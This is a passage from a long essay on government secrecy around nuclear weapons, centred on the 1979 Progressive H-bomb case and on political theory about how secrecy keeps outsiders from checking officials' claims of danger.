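The Livermore team worked on the cheap part of a weapons program. The laboratory excluded engineering from the work and told the team to ignore the production of nuclear material. An appendix to the laboratory's summary report estimated that plants to make the plutonium would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and would need several hundred staff. DeVolpi and colleagues thought that a country starting from Morland's article would still need a development program costing billions of dollars.

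A builder also needs tacit knowledge, the skills people learn by practice and from experienced colleagues. Frank told his audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a weapon, but most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer. Wellerstein thinks the hardest part of designing a bomb is having any confidence that it will work. The established nuclear powers gained that confidence from thousands of test explosions.

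Secrecy about ideas doesn't affect access to these things, so it may add no delay at all. If a country needs five years to build a plutonium plant and three to design a bomb, and works on both at once, it will finish the design first. A group that steals its material has no plant to build, so the lack of a design may be what stops it. However, Wellerstein notes that terrorists could settle for an explosion too weak to interest a government and still cause terrible damage. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Selden said that a terrorist group could certainly build a weapon if it had real technical skill and a lot of resources. Design secrecy is therefore most useful against small groups, and much more so if governments also guard the material.

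### When secrecy is worth most

Secrecy gains the most time when few other groups can make the discovery and are trying to. Suppose each outside group has a one-in-ten chance of finding a secret in any year, independently of the others. The secret then has a 59 percent chance of lasting five years if there is one group, but only a 7 percent chance if there are five.

How much harm secrecy does depends on whether defenders need the information. A guard can protect plutonium without knowing how to design a bomb. But vaccine developers need to study a dangerous virus, and engineers cannot repair a software flaw they don't know about. Secrecy can also lead the people who impose it to make bad decisions. Shortly before the First World War, the British navy secretly chose a system for aiming its guns. According to Quist's history, the secrecy was a major reason it chose an inferior one, and it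 suffered severely for that choice at the Battle of Jutland.

A small, well-defined secret is the easiest to justify. The physicists who withheld the carbon measurement could say exactly what they were withholding and share it with the colleagues who needed it, without restricting the rest of physics. They could also tell that the secret was out once someone else published the same number. Restricted Data is a much larger category, and its boundary is much less certain.

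## The Progressive case of 1979

Howard Morland started looking for the design of the hydrogen bomb before he knew that it was secret. He wanted a diagram for a slide show and a model to take to lectures, with each part bearing the logo of the company that made it, to show the industry behind the bomb. As Morland (1999) recalls in *The Holocaust Bomb*, he learned from a book by Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, that the central idea was still unpublished. He doubted this, so he collected encyclopedia articles on the subject, including one by Edward Teller and one by Hans Bethe, and found that their explanations differed. He reasoned that they could not all be right, but that some of them might be.

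In 1978 the editors of *The Progressive* asked Howard Morland to write about government secrecy. He spent six months reading, interviewing people and visiting plants, and tried out his guesses on physicists. Two of them, Alexander DeVolpi and Theodore Postol, worked at Argonne National Laboratory, a government-funded lab that does not design weapons. They had no access to hydrogen bomb secrets then, so they were free to tell him what seemed plausible. They and two Argonne colleagues, Gerald Marsh and George Stanford, later helped with the magazine's defense, so their book *Born Secret* is an account by participants.

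In February 1979 the managing editor, Samuel Day, sent all four a draft to review. DeVolpi and colleagues found serious technical errors in it, and some ideas that were new to them and seemed plausible. The draft had none of the numbers a builder would need, and they couldn't tell how closely it matched a real warhead. Most of them expected no harm from publication, but they recommended extensive changes and thought Morland could criticize secrecy with far less detail about bombs.

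### Samuel Day and the "mystique"

Stanford telephoned Day with a further objection. He said the article might take some of the mystique out of the hydrogen bomb and prompt a government to begin research it would otherwise not have started. Day thought that removing the mystique was one of the best reasons to publish. He believed the mystique did not deter any government that had the industry and the desire to build such a bomb, and that its real function was to keep the public from knowing about the weapon, which let vested interests continue the arms race unhindered.

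Nobody in the case had good evidence about foreign governments' private plans, so it was hard to judge whether the mystique deterred them. Day's other claim is easier to assess if it describes an effect rather than a motive. Morland later quoted Oppenheimer's remark that no responsible person will offer an opinion where he believes that somebody else knows the truth and he does not. If people behave this way, officials can discourage criticism by appearing to know something decisive, even after the secret has leaked. This doesn't show that they keep secrets for that purpose.

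The Federation of American Scientists, a group founded to work for nuclear arms control, opposed publishing the article and tried to arrange a compromise, according to the Secrecy & Government Bulletin's *Twenty Years After* (1999). Some weapons-laboratory physicists supported the magazine. So opinions on the article also didn't divide neatly between insiders who wanted more weapons and outsiders who wanted fewer.

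A graduate student who was reviewing the article gave his copy of the draft to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rathjens telephoned the magazine with arguments similar to Stanford's. When the editors rejected them, he sent the draft to the Energy Department and told the editors he had done so. The editors then submitted the final version themselves. Morland writes that he and the editors were willing to provoke a test case, so their request for an accuracy check was less innocent than the court's findings suggest.

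### The restraining order and the affidavits

On March 7 the magazine's lawyer told the department that the magazine would publish the article unless the government promptly obtained a restraining order. The government sued the next day. The first judge disqualified himself, and the case went to Robert Warren in Milwaukee, who heard both sides on March 9 and temporarily barred publication. According to Morland, Warren had not yet read the article. He said he would want to think hard before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, then the dictator of Uganda.

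The day after the order, Energy Secretary James Schlesinger phoned editors at four major newspapers, partly to discourage them from printing the article themselves. One editor asked whether he cared about the legal precedent or the article. "Both," he answered. "Either would be sufficient." Many editors were willing to wait at first. *The New York Times* called a week or two of restraint "a tolerable price" for a monthly magazine.

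Both sides spent the next two weeks collecting sworn statements. Excerpts appeared that May in *The United States vs. The Progressive*. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance said that publishing the article would irreparably harm national security, but that he lacked the scientific training to assess its disclosures and was relying on other officials. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense and a physicist who had once directed Livermore, warned that publication would substantially increase the risk of more countries getting hydrogen bombs. In the most influential statement, Bethe said that the article correctly described the essential design despite some errors, and that he did not believe scientists outside the government's weapons programs knew these ideas.

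On the other side, Day had gathered statements from more than half a dozen scientists, including the Livermore physicists Ray Kidder and Hugh DeWitt. Kidder had previously held extensive responsibility for designing hydrogen bombs. The defense's experts said that a competent physicist could work out the article's ideas from published sources, and one said it would take hours. Another doubted that people who worked with classified information could judge what others might deduce without it.

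That doubt applies to both sides. Neither Bethe nor Kidder could easily read the public literature as a newcomer would, and the published clues may have looked plainer to Kidder because he already knew the answer. The Argonne physicists had read Morland's draft before they said that others could deduce its contents. Nobody proposed a fair test, which would have given the literature to physicists who had never seen the answer, much as Livermore had done with the atomic bomb in the 1960s.

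### Synthesis as a secret

Warren granted a preliminary injunction on March 26, barring publication until the courts decided the case. As far as he knew, it was the first of its kind in American history. In the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren reasoned that the earlier case was different because the history described events at least three years old, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute covered it.

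The government argued that it could treat even public information as secret once a writer had combined it into something dangerous. Warren accepted that combining the information mattered, since Morland had needed enough expertise to recognize relevant facts and enough luck or judgment to guess correctly. Warren compared this to the work of G. I. Taylor, a British physicist who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Most people who saw the photograph could not have done the calculation.

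Warren was right that a good synthesis can be more useful than its sources. But Taylor is an awkward example for a supporter of secrecy, because he didn't need anyone to assemble the answer for him. The government feared foreign weapons scientists, who would presumably be more capable than a freelance journalist. Warren found that the article could "materially reduce" the time certain countries needed by steering them away from dead ends, but he didn't say by how much. He mentioned French physicists who overlooked a simple point about chain reactions in the late 1930s, a mistake nobody caught for about a year.

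He also made the stronger finding that some of the article's essential ideas had never appeared in public. He hardly needed the argument about synthesis unless this finding was wrong, in which case the whole order depended on that argument.

### The disparity of risk

Warren then compared the two mistakes he might make. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously infringe freedom of the press, but a later court could correct the mistake. If he wrongly allowed it, he might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." He decided that this "disparity of risk" justified the injunction.

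Warren compared how bad each mistake would be but not how likely it was. A one-in-ten chance of annihilation and a one-in-a-billion chance call for different orders, and Warren did not say where between them he thought the article fell. For the article to cause a nuclear war, a government would have to learn something new from it, choose to build a hydrogen bomb, find the scientists and factories, and then use the weapon or provoke someone else to use one. Warren himself thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide. Without some estimate of likelihood, the disparity of risk would favor the government in any case about a sufficiently terrible weapon, however little a publication added.

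Warren had also accepted that the harm must be "direct, immediate and irreparable," the test two justices had set out in the Pentagon Papers case. Yet according to a government affidavit, the countries that had hydrogen bombs had taken two to nine years to develop them after their first atomic explosions. Harm that comes through a foreign weapons program is not immediate in any ordinary sense. Warren's best answer would have been that the government loses control of the information at once, no matter when the damage follows.

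His comparison also assumed that the injunction would harm only free speech. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, believed that open debate about weapons made the country safer than secrecy did. If he was even partly right, suppressing the article also put lives at risk. That effect and the article's contribution to a future war were both small and very hard to estimate.

### Technical detail and public debate

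Warren thought the deletions would not harm public debate at all, since the government wanted to remove only technical passages. The Federation's director, Jeremy Stone, had similarly said that supporters of a nuclear test ban lost nothing by not knowing how the bomb worked. DeVolpi and colleagues replied that the Federation's own public statements relied on advisers such as Bethe, who knew those details or consulted people who did.

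The argument over a test ban shows how technical such a debate can become. In 1978 Donald Kerr, a senior Energy Department official, told Congress that resolving faults in stored warheads sometimes required a test explosion. Two former leaders of the Los Alamos laboratory and one of its longtime consultants answered that the need for such a test was "rare to the point of nonexistence." Robert Thorn, a Los Alamos official, defended the need for tests. Asked for examples of materials that the laboratory could no longer obtain, he mentioned adhesives that had turned out to be carcinogenic and other materials that were classified.

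Outsiders needed technical judgment to follow this dispute, so Warren's line between technical detail and policy is less clear than he made it. But he was mostly right on this subject, because outsiders got that judgment from experts with long experience inside the system, and they could not have learned from Morland's description of the bomb whether an old warhead still worked.

His argument was weaker when applied to Morland's aim, which was to prove that the most famous secret in the country was easy to find. The obvious way to prove this was to find the secret and publish it. If the key passages had been missing, readers would have had to take Morland's word. But independent experts could have checked his claim without publishing the details, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had suggested something close to that.

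### The experts and the mediators

The ACLU, supported by three of the Argonne physicists, wanted the court to appoint a panel of experts to advise Warren on how dangerous the article was. He declined, saying it would "merely proliferate the opinions of experts arrayed on both sides." After reading all the affidavits, he had concluded that wise and patriotic people could hold opposite views. *The New York Times*, by then firmly against the injunction, wrote that he had "yielded in the end to the authority of distinguished Government witnesses."

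On the same day, Warren proposed a different kind of panel. Each side would name two senior weapons scientists and two representatives of the media. Warren would choose two people from each profession and recruit a lawyer or retired judge to lead them. All five would need clearances, and they would have ten days to help the parties agree on what to delete. He gave both sides until two o'clock that afternoon to decide. According to the press report *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, he issued his ruling after this last plea for voluntary censorship failed.

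The experts would have advised the judge on whether the government was right about the danger. The mediators' job was to negotiate deletions, which made sense only if the article contained something that needed deleting. The magazine's whole argument was that the article revealed no secret, so accepting mediation meant giving up much of its case.

Private letters between two of the witnesses suggest that Warren was too pessimistic about experts. Kidder believed that Bethe had signed his affidavit without seeing all the relevant evidence, and wrote to him in April. By the end of the summer they had exchanged ten letters, which Morland posted online as *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* (2002).

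Bethe gave a better argument for secrecy than Warren did. He assumed West Germany and Japan could find the idea if they wanted it, but he worried about countries such as South Africa and Argentina, which had competent scientists who might not be "quite good enough to get the main idea on their own." An easy route to the hydrogen bomb might even tempt them to start by building an atomic bomb. He also pointed out that Morland had visited sensitive plants that would never have admitted a South African or Argentine, so Morland's success did not show what a foreign government could learn from abroad.

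Kidder replied that any country able to build an atomic bomb could also assemble a competent team to search the open literature, and that such a team would certainly find the answer. He added that a country would need a series of nuclear tests before it could rely on a hydrogen bomb, and that the likely sanctions, or even military attack, would affect its decision far more than a magazine article would. Bethe found this argument "well taken" but said he believed in defense in depth and wanted to keep the principle secret for as long as feasible.

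Kidder's most telling document was a November 1977 letter from Arthur Thomas, Livermore's classification officer, to John Griffin, the Energy Department's director of classification. Thomas reported that uncleared scientists in several countries seemed to know about one of the classified ideas, and he asked whether staying silent about it had any real advantage. The letter concerned fusion energy research, so it doesn't show that those scientists had worked out a weapon. But Griffin was one of the two officials who later identified Restricted Data in Morland's article, and the government kept Thomas's letter secret until 2001. Bethe thought the letter was relevant, though he called the spread it described a slow leak and the article a blowout.

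In an undated last note, Bethe wrote that he still disagreed with Kidder about why the French hydrogen bomb had taken so long, but that on two of the published articles "you are right." Kidder reads this as an admission that the secret was already out. That seems too strong. In his previous letter, Kidder had said about these articles only that the pictures in one were classified under the government's own guide and that the other directed readers to a more explicit source, and Bethe may have been conceding only those points.

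Within four months, the leading witnesses for the government and the defense had agreed on what some of the documents contained and had traced much of their remaining disagreement to how competent a foreign team would be. Bethe, the government's witness, thought that without the lawsuit they might have reached "some agreement on middle ground." Judge Warren would have found a summary of where they agreed and disagreed far more useful than another stack of affidavits, but neither man sent him one.

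### Two trials

Much of the case was closed to the public. The government gave the court a fuller account of the hydrogen bomb than Morland had written, and only people with clearances could see it. Forty-five people on the defense side, including lawyers, typists and expert witnesses, received special clearances, as did twenty-three judges and court staff. Before the March hearing, the Justice Department refused to clear three physicists who supported the magazine, and two others refused clearances on principle, so none of the five could legally read the article they were giving evidence about.

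Morland, Knoll and Day also refused clearances, which they regarded as permanent gag orders. They let their lawyers enter the closed proceedings and agreed not to ask too many questions about them. Morland discovered only after the case ended that his lawyers had told the appeals court, as part of his defense, that he had described one of the key ideas incorrectly. Griffin had marked thirty-six paragraphs of the article as containing secrets. Morland wrote two decades later that the government still would not reveal what type of secret it had found in eleven of them.

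Warren's court also ordered Morland to name the last holder of each copy of the manuscript. He had been handing out copies since January to people who had helped with a phrase or put him up for the night. He gave the names on his lawyer's advice, and FBI agents then visited the people he had named. A later lawyer told him he should have fought the order.

### Officials confirm the article

The Argonne physicists could not tell whether Morland's description was correct until the lawsuit, when government witnesses told them in public affidavits. Thorn, by then the acting director of Los Alamos, wrote that the article was perhaps as suggestive as the original outline by Teller and Ulam. Another government expert said it described the basic design of American weapons. After decades of "no comment," these statements were unusually informative to anyone who had seen the article.

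The four physicists wrote to Senator John Glenn, who chaired a subcommittee on nuclear proliferation, to describe this apparent breach of security. Five or six weeks later, his staff sent the letter to the Energy Department for comment. The department classified it, and so gained control over a complaint to Congress about how officials had handled a secret. The *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, printed the letter in defiance of the government. Seven newspapers eventually did so, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*.

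Wilson asks whether the government leaked the secret itself by trying to suppress the article. It probably did leak something, but it had no easy alternative. To win in court, it had to persuade a judge that the information was dangerous, which was hard to do without admitting that the information was accurate. Sealing every such statement would have protected the secret better but left the public with even less evidence for judging the censorship. Kidder concluded that if the government was going to lose anyway, it should have let the article appear without comment. Bethe asked whether officials should then let anyone publish a major military secret for fear of drawing attention to it, and called such a rule intolerable.

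### The report on the open shelf

In the spring the defense learned that the government had already made the secret public. Officials had mistakenly declassified two weapons reports, UCRL-4725 and UCRL-5280, and the library at Los Alamos had put them on its public shelves. According to the magazine, they stayed there for several years. The government removed them once it noticed the error. In June both sides agreed that UCRL-5280 revealed all three of the concepts the government had called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb.

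The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, and on June 15 he refused. He held that releasing the reports by mistake had not legally put them in "the public domain," because the government could take them back. He called it "a matter of conjecture" whether a foreign agent had read them. He also found recent newspaper and magazine articles about the bomb too vague and speculative to count.

Under the judge's reasoning, very little could show that a secret was out. He discounted what writers without official knowledge wrote because they could only speculate, and the two official reports, though accurate, because they had been released by mistake. He also shifted the burden of proof. In March the government bore a heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint, but in June he kept the injunction because nobody had shown that it was ineffective. Courts often expect a party that wants to change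 an existing order to give reasons, but here the magazine would have had to find out what foreign intelligence services had copied from a library in New Mexico.

Because this ruling was classified, the defendants' lawyers who had security clearances had to continue the appeal without telling their clients why they had lost.

### The appeal and Hansen's letter

The appeal moved slowly, partly because of the defense's own choices. Its lawyers took 81 days to file their opening brief and asked for a faster hearing only on June 15, four days before the appeals court's summer recess. When that court kept its September date, they turned to the Supreme Court, which ruled on July 2 that they had given up any right to a faster hearing by waiting so long. According to a dissenting opinion, courts should review an order against publication without unnecessary delay, whatever the lawyers had done.

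On appeal the government added the argument that the First Amendment does not protect technical information. This argument would have applied to much more than weapons, and the *Chicago Tribune* warned that many public disputes about modern dangers depend on technical facts. The judges heard the case in mid-September but never had to answer the question.

Charles Hansen, a 32-year-old computer programmer in California, had been running a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information. He sent the entries to the Energy Department for approval, and the first one it classified would win. He then wrote his own account in an eighteen-page letter to Senator Charles Percy, without having seen Morland's article. Hansen wanted to show how much an amateur could deduce, and to know why the government had not prosecuted prominent insiders who he believed had revealed real secrets.

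The department classified Hansen's letter and obtained an order to stop the *Daily Californian* from printing it. On September 16 the *Madison Press Connection*, a small newspaper run by striking journalists, published it anyway. The government abandoned its case against *The Progressive* the next day. On October 1 the appeals court dismissed the appeal without an opinion, and Morland's article appeared unchanged in the November issue.

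Officials did not accept that two amateurs, Morland and Hansen, had found the secret by themselves. Babcock and O'Toole (1979) reported in *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* that the Energy Department suspected scientists at Argonne and Livermore of passing on classified information. One source said that the language of Hansen's letter resembled the government's secret briefs. DeVolpi and Marsh, who had clearances by then, looked for the resemblance and did not find it. A year later, the Justice Department announced that it would prosecute nobody. That doesn't prove that Morland and Hansen worked unaided, but Kidder's case against secrecy rested on the published literature, so it would hold even if they had help.

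In its motion to end the case, the government warned that some of its own secret filings were more sensitive than Morland's article. The lawsuit was meant to keep his account of the hydrogen bomb secret, but it had produced a better account that the courts then had to guard.

### Effects on proliferation

No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the help of Morland's article. More than twenty years later, Morland noted that the world still had the same five acknowledged hydrogen bomb powers as in 1979. North Korea has since announced a hydrogen bomb test, in 2017, and India had already claimed one in 1998, though outside experts have questioned India's claim. No public evidence links either program to the article.

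The physicist Freeman Dyson first told Morland that millions of people would suffer if the article was published. By 1984 he thought that publication had taken the scientific glory out of weapons design, and that this had probably helped to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The timing is poor evidence for that, just as a bomb test by another country in 1985 would have been poor evidence against Morland. Pakistan was working toward its own weapon in those years and got the design from China, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Seminal Issues as Viewed through the Lens of The Progressive Case*. The Project, which tracks the spread of such weapons, adds that the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan later sold that design to Libya, and that the machines for making bomb material were far more important than the design. These were atomic bombs, so the example bears only indirectly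 on the secret in Morland's article.

The record since 1979 cannot prove that the article was harmless. If publication raised by ten percentage points the chance that one more country would build a hydrogen bomb, nine times out of ten the world would look the same as if Morland had never written the article. A foreign program might also have used it to save a year and kept that secret. Even if someone found such a program, it would be hard to attribute the gain to Morland, because Hansen's letter, the library reports and the government's own affidavits became available at about the same time. The record is therefore consistent with Bethe's modest worry that the article might help or tempt a few countries, but it gives much less support to Warren's finding that publication "will result in" immediate damage.

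After publication, the boundary of the secret remained unclear, even to experts. In 1999 Sam Cohen, a former weapons designer who had invented the neutron bomb, accused a congressional committee of revealing a classified warhead design in a report. The drawing had appeared in a national news magazine four years earlier, and according to Secrecy & Government Bulletin, it showed little more than *The Progressive* had and repeated one of Morland's mistakes.

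### The precedent

The magazine got to publish its article but did not get the constitutional ruling it wanted. Once its lawyers argued that the information was already public, the case depended on whether someone had already disclosed it. Morland complained that they had ended up defending a right to republish. Knoll later wished he had printed the article at once in defiance of the court, although that could have led to a criminal trial.

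By withdrawing, the government avoided a decision that might have struck down the born-secret rule, but it also lost the chance that a higher court would uphold it. Warren's order lapsed with the case. His opinion remains in the law reports, and another judge may find it persuasive. Warren had concluded that the likely harm would have justified an injunction even without the Atomic Energy Act. On that reasoning, the government could seek to stop the publication of any sufficiently dangerous information, even if it had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

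## Why outsiders cannot check a danger they may not see

Judge Warren could read Morland's article and the secret filings about it, yet he struggled to decide which physicists to believe. Most outsiders are in a worse position. They have not seen the secret, and most of the people who could explain it to them have promised not to. The argument that this entrenches incumbents has five steps:

1. To judge how dangerous a secret is, a person has to see it.
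2. Incumbents decide who may see it.
3. Outsiders who have not seen it make mistakes about it.
4. Incumbents cite those mistakes as a reason to keep outsiders out.
5. The evidence that a secret has lost its value is also secret, so outsiders cannot show that the rules should end.

Two parts of this argument follow from logic alone. If a danger lies in the details of a design, nobody can assess it without knowing those details. And nobody can show that a secret has lost its value without comparing it with what other people know. The rest depends on the facts, since incumbents could let more people in, outsiders could guess well, and officials could respond to an uninformed mistake by informing people. Even the two logical parts assume that outsiders have no other way to get the information, but the Livermore physicists designed a bomb from public sources.

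### Weber on official secrets

The German sociologist Max Weber gave a general reason to expect incumbents to guard their control. He argued early in the twentieth century, in a chapter published in English as *Bureaucracy* (1968), that every bureaucracy tries to increase the trained insider's advantage by keeping its knowledge and intentions secret. He thought whoever was formally in charge, whether a king, a parliament or the voters, was "in the position of a dilettante facing the expert." When Frederick the Great issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom in Prussia, his officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas.

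Weber accepted that armies, diplomats and companies with competitors need secrecy, but he complained that officials extend the "office secret" far beyond such cases and defend it fanatically. Translators differ on how harshly he judged their motives. Harper's translation in *Weber* (2009) says officials resist parliament out of "a pure lust for power," but the German text printed above it describes a sure instinct for power. The milder wording is enough to support the entrenchment claim.

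In another passage, quoted in Healy's *Official Secrets* (2006), Weber separates technical knowledge from what officials learn through their work, including from files that only they hold. This distinction explains how a fully competent scientist can still be an outsider. A physicist can read everything published about fission and still not know what a foreign weapons program is missing. Weber thought only private businesses knew more than officials about their own field, because a business loses money when it gets its facts wrong. Hydrogen bombs have no private market, so no business is in that position.

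Weber's "every" is too strong, as O'Leary's disclosures at the Energy Department show, though she made them from the top, as a political appointee.

### Mistakes made in ignorance

In *On Liberty, the Right to Know, and Public Discourse* (1999), the economist Joseph Stiglitz compared officials to company managers. Managers who keep information from shareholders make a takeover harder, because a rival team cannot tell what it would be taking on. Stiglitz argued that government secrecy protects incumbents in a similar way. A challenger who lacks information is more likely to propose something that does not suit the situation, and voters are less sure how replacing the incumbents would turn out. Some people who could do the job better may never try, because they cannot tell whether they would improve matters.

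Outsiders may be competent and still have a worse record than incumbents because they cannot read the files. Suppose, with invented figures, that incumbents decide correctly 80 percent of the time and outsiders 60 percent, but that the same outsiders would reach 85 percent if they could read the files. Anyone comparing the two records might reasonably prefer the incumbents, since nobody would observe the 85 percent unless someone opened the files.

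The comparison is also biased because outsiders publish their mistakes, while incumbents can often classify theirs. Stiglitz describes how secrecy can make this worse. To protect a secret, officials involve fewer people in a decision, and so lose some who would have given useful advice. They then make more mistakes, become more defensive and involve even fewer people. In *Removing Knowledge*, the historian of science Peter Galison (2004) gives two expensive examples, the atomic-powered airplane and the X-ray laser. He believes that neither would have survived open international review.

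Incumbents often answer critics by saying that anyone who knew what they know would agree with them. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* quotes the reported main author of a 1984 presidential directive that would have given the Defense Department control over some unclassified civilian data. He cited a threat from hostile foreign agencies and added, "I can't reveal the particulars of that threat, but it is expanding daily." He may have been right, but listeners had no way to check. Officials could test the claim that informed critics would agree with them by briefing a few skeptics and counting how many change their minds.

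Secrecy can also hurt the people in office. In the 1960 presidential election, John F. Kennedy said the United States had fallen behind the Soviet Union in missiles. Secret flights over Soviet territory had produced evidence against this, but Richard Nixon, the candidate of the party in power, could not reveal it. He lost narrowly. Stiglitz's barrier to entry therefore protects the agencies that hold the files more reliably than it protects the politicians above them.

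### How to tell when a secret has expired

Epistemology is the study of how people gain knowledge, and Galison calls classification an "antiepistemology," a theory of how to stop knowledge from spreading. He works through a Defense Department handbook for officials who write classification rules. These officials must find out what others already know, including unpublished work in unfriendly countries, before they can estimate how much the United States gains by keeping the information secret. To do this, they have to ask the intelligence services.

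An outsider who reconstructs the whole secret still lacks much of what she needs to judge the danger, because governments usually also classify what they know about their rivals. The 1977 letter from Livermore's classification officer, for instance, would have helped the public judge the Progressive case, but it was secret.

Rivals sometimes provide the evidence by testing a weapon or publishing a method. This shows that one country knows the secret, but incumbents can reply, as Bethe did to Kidder, that secrecy still holds back other countries. Bethe's reply was reasonable, but it meant that no single disclosure could settle the question.

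How hard it is for outsiders to check a danger depends partly on how much officials remove. In 1950 American scientists could say that a neutron striking certain uranium or plutonium nuclei might release a gamma ray, but they could not say how likely this was. An outsider who knows that one number is missing can try to measure it, but if officials remove a whole field, she may not know what to ask. Galison thinks both approaches fail, because whole fields are too expensive to guard and single facts are too closely connected to the rest of science. He compares removing single facts to making a picture unreadable by picking off the vital pixels one at a time. He overstates this a little, because the wartime secret about carbon was mostly a single measurement, and it stayed secret.

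### A worked example

An outsider who cannot see the evidence can still use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to judge how much to believe the incumbents. The result depends on how much more often people would make a claim if it were true than if it were false. The figures below are invented for illustration and do not describe any real agency.

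Suppose incumbents could claim a danger in 1,000 cases, and the danger is real in 700 of them. An outsider who knows only this should put the chance of danger in any one case at 70 percent. Suppose also that incumbents say "too dangerous to show" 99 percent of the time when the danger is real, or in 693 cases, and 90 percent of the time when it is not, or in 270 cases. The outsider then hears the warning in 963 cases, of which 693 are real, so hearing it should raise her estimate only from 70 to about 72 percent.

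Now a reviewer looks at the secret and agrees with the incumbents. An independent reviewer agrees in 90 percent of cases where the danger is real and 20 percent of cases where it is not. A captive reviewer, who depends on the incumbents or has absorbed their outlook, also agrees in 90 percent of the real cases, but in 85 percent of the others.

| What the outsider hears | How often, if the danger is real | How often, if it is not | Her belief afterward |
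|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents say "too dangerous to show" | 99% | 90% | about 72% |
| An independent reviewer then agrees | 90% | 20% | about 92% |
| A captive reviewer agrees instead | 90% | 85% | about 73% |

Both reviewers are equally good at recognizing a real danger, but only the independent one usually rejects a false alarm. If the independent reviewer disagreed with the incumbents, the outsider's belief would fall from 72 percent to about 24 percent, while a captive reviewer's disagreement would lower it only to 63 percent. Agreement from one independent reviewer would raise the outsider's belief as much as agreement from 27 captive reviewers who had each formed a separate opinion. In practice, the captive reviewers would probably have attended the same briefings, so their opinions would not be separate.

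The outsider in this example is relying almost entirely on what she believed before the incumbents spoke. A 70 percent chance of a terrible danger may still be reason enough for her to accept secrecy.

She also has to guess which kind of reviewer she is listening to. If she thinks the two kinds are equally likely, the reviewer's agreement raises her belief to about 81 percent. To make a better guess, she would need to know how the reviewer had handled earlier false alarms, and incumbents may have kept those secret too.

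### Dahl on guardianship

The political scientist Robert Dahl asked whether the public should leave such questions to qualified people. "Guardianship," an idea he traces to Plato's *Republic*, is rule by a minority with superior moral understanding, technical knowledge and devotion to the public good. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book on controlling nuclear weapons, Dahl (1985) grants that probably no other policies support guardianship better than nuclear policies do, but he still rejects it.

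Dahl's main reason is that technical skill does not equip anyone to answer moral questions. He asks readers to compare two strategies. One has a good chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but if it failed, virtually every American would die. The other is much less likely to prevent war, but if it failed, perhaps a quarter of the population would die. A physicist can help estimate the probabilities, but has no special authority on which risk a country should take. Dahl adds that experts can be as inconsistent as anyone else when they weigh risks. In experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people changed their choice between two disease programs when the same outcomes were described differently, and sophisticated people did so as often as naive ones.

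Outsiders therefore have a good claim to judge such choices, though they still need honest estimates of the risks. Dahl warned that nuclear planners' mistakes tend to stay hidden, perhaps until it is too late to correct them. He thought critics with common sense had judged one public decision, to put several warheads on each missile, better than the planners had. The critics predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same, and it did.

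In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko objects to Dahl's general case for democracy that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others. Even if that is right, someone has to identify those people. A clearance is a poor way to do it because it tests whether a person will keep secrets, which is weak evidence of good judgment about war and peace.

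Dahl also distinguishes delegated authority, which the people can take back, from alienated authority, which they can recover only by revolution. He regarded American nuclear officials as delegates under real, if imperfect, political control. Entrenchment falls between the two, because voters keep the legal power to replace the officials but lack the information to know when to use it.

He thought secrecy caused only part of the problem, and that the problem might be temporary. In passages from his 1953 essay, reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016), he wrote that atomic energy seemed to defy wide popular understanding "secrecy or no." He allowed that control by a few people might be "no more than a passing adjustment to a novel situation."

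### Thompson and Sagar on judging secrecy itself

Citizens cannot hold officials to account for a policy they know nothing about, but some policies fail if everyone knows about them. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson proposes reducing this conflict by keeping particular facts secret while debating in public what kinds of facts officials may hide, and why. People can approve the use of unmarked police cars, for example, without knowing where the cars are. On this view, outsiders can judge the rules that protect a weapon design without seeing the design.

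This solution is hard to apply to nuclear weapons. Van Buuren, in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), cites Thompson for the view that secrecy is acceptable only if officials eventually publish what they hid and the public can discuss what is still hidden. American nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to be declassified, by which time the responsible officials have usually left office or died. Some secrets are hard to discuss even in general terms. A government that is bluffing about nuclear retaliation cannot admit it, or even admit that it may mislead voters about it, without weakening the threat. However, van Buuren argues that governments could be open about the costs, risks and history of their arsenals if they relied on the mere existence of the weapons to deter an attack.

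Rahul Sagar, another political theorist, asked in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) who can tell whether officials are abusing secrecy. He argues that judges and legislators, the usual answer, often lack the relevant information and cannot easily estimate the harm of releasing it, so they defer to the executive. If they had full access, they would have to deliberate in secret, and the public could not tell how well they did it. He concludes that unauthorized leaks are the most credible check, though an anonymous leaker may have partisan motives that readers cannot see.

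The courts' record fits Sagar's account. Since 1974 American judges have been able to examine classified documents in private when someone sues for their release. Yet *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* reports that, as of 1986, no federal appeals court had upheld, on the merits, a lower court's rejection of an agency's classification claim. An appeals court finally upheld a disclosure order against the FBI in 1995. Judges defer partly because any prediction of harm to national security is speculative, so they may need to see a secret to judge it and still be unable to judge it well. The agencies may have been right nearly every time, but judges who always deferred would have produced the same record, so outsiders can learn little from the judges' agreement.

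### Ordinary trust in experts

Defenders of secrecy can reply that everyone depends on experts, from surgeons to aircraft engineers. This argument is strongest for a narrow technical secret such as the carbon measurement, and weaker when the experts also control the evidence about their own performance. Aircraft engineers lack that control, because airline passengers can count crashes without understanding an engine and independent engineers can examine the wreckage.

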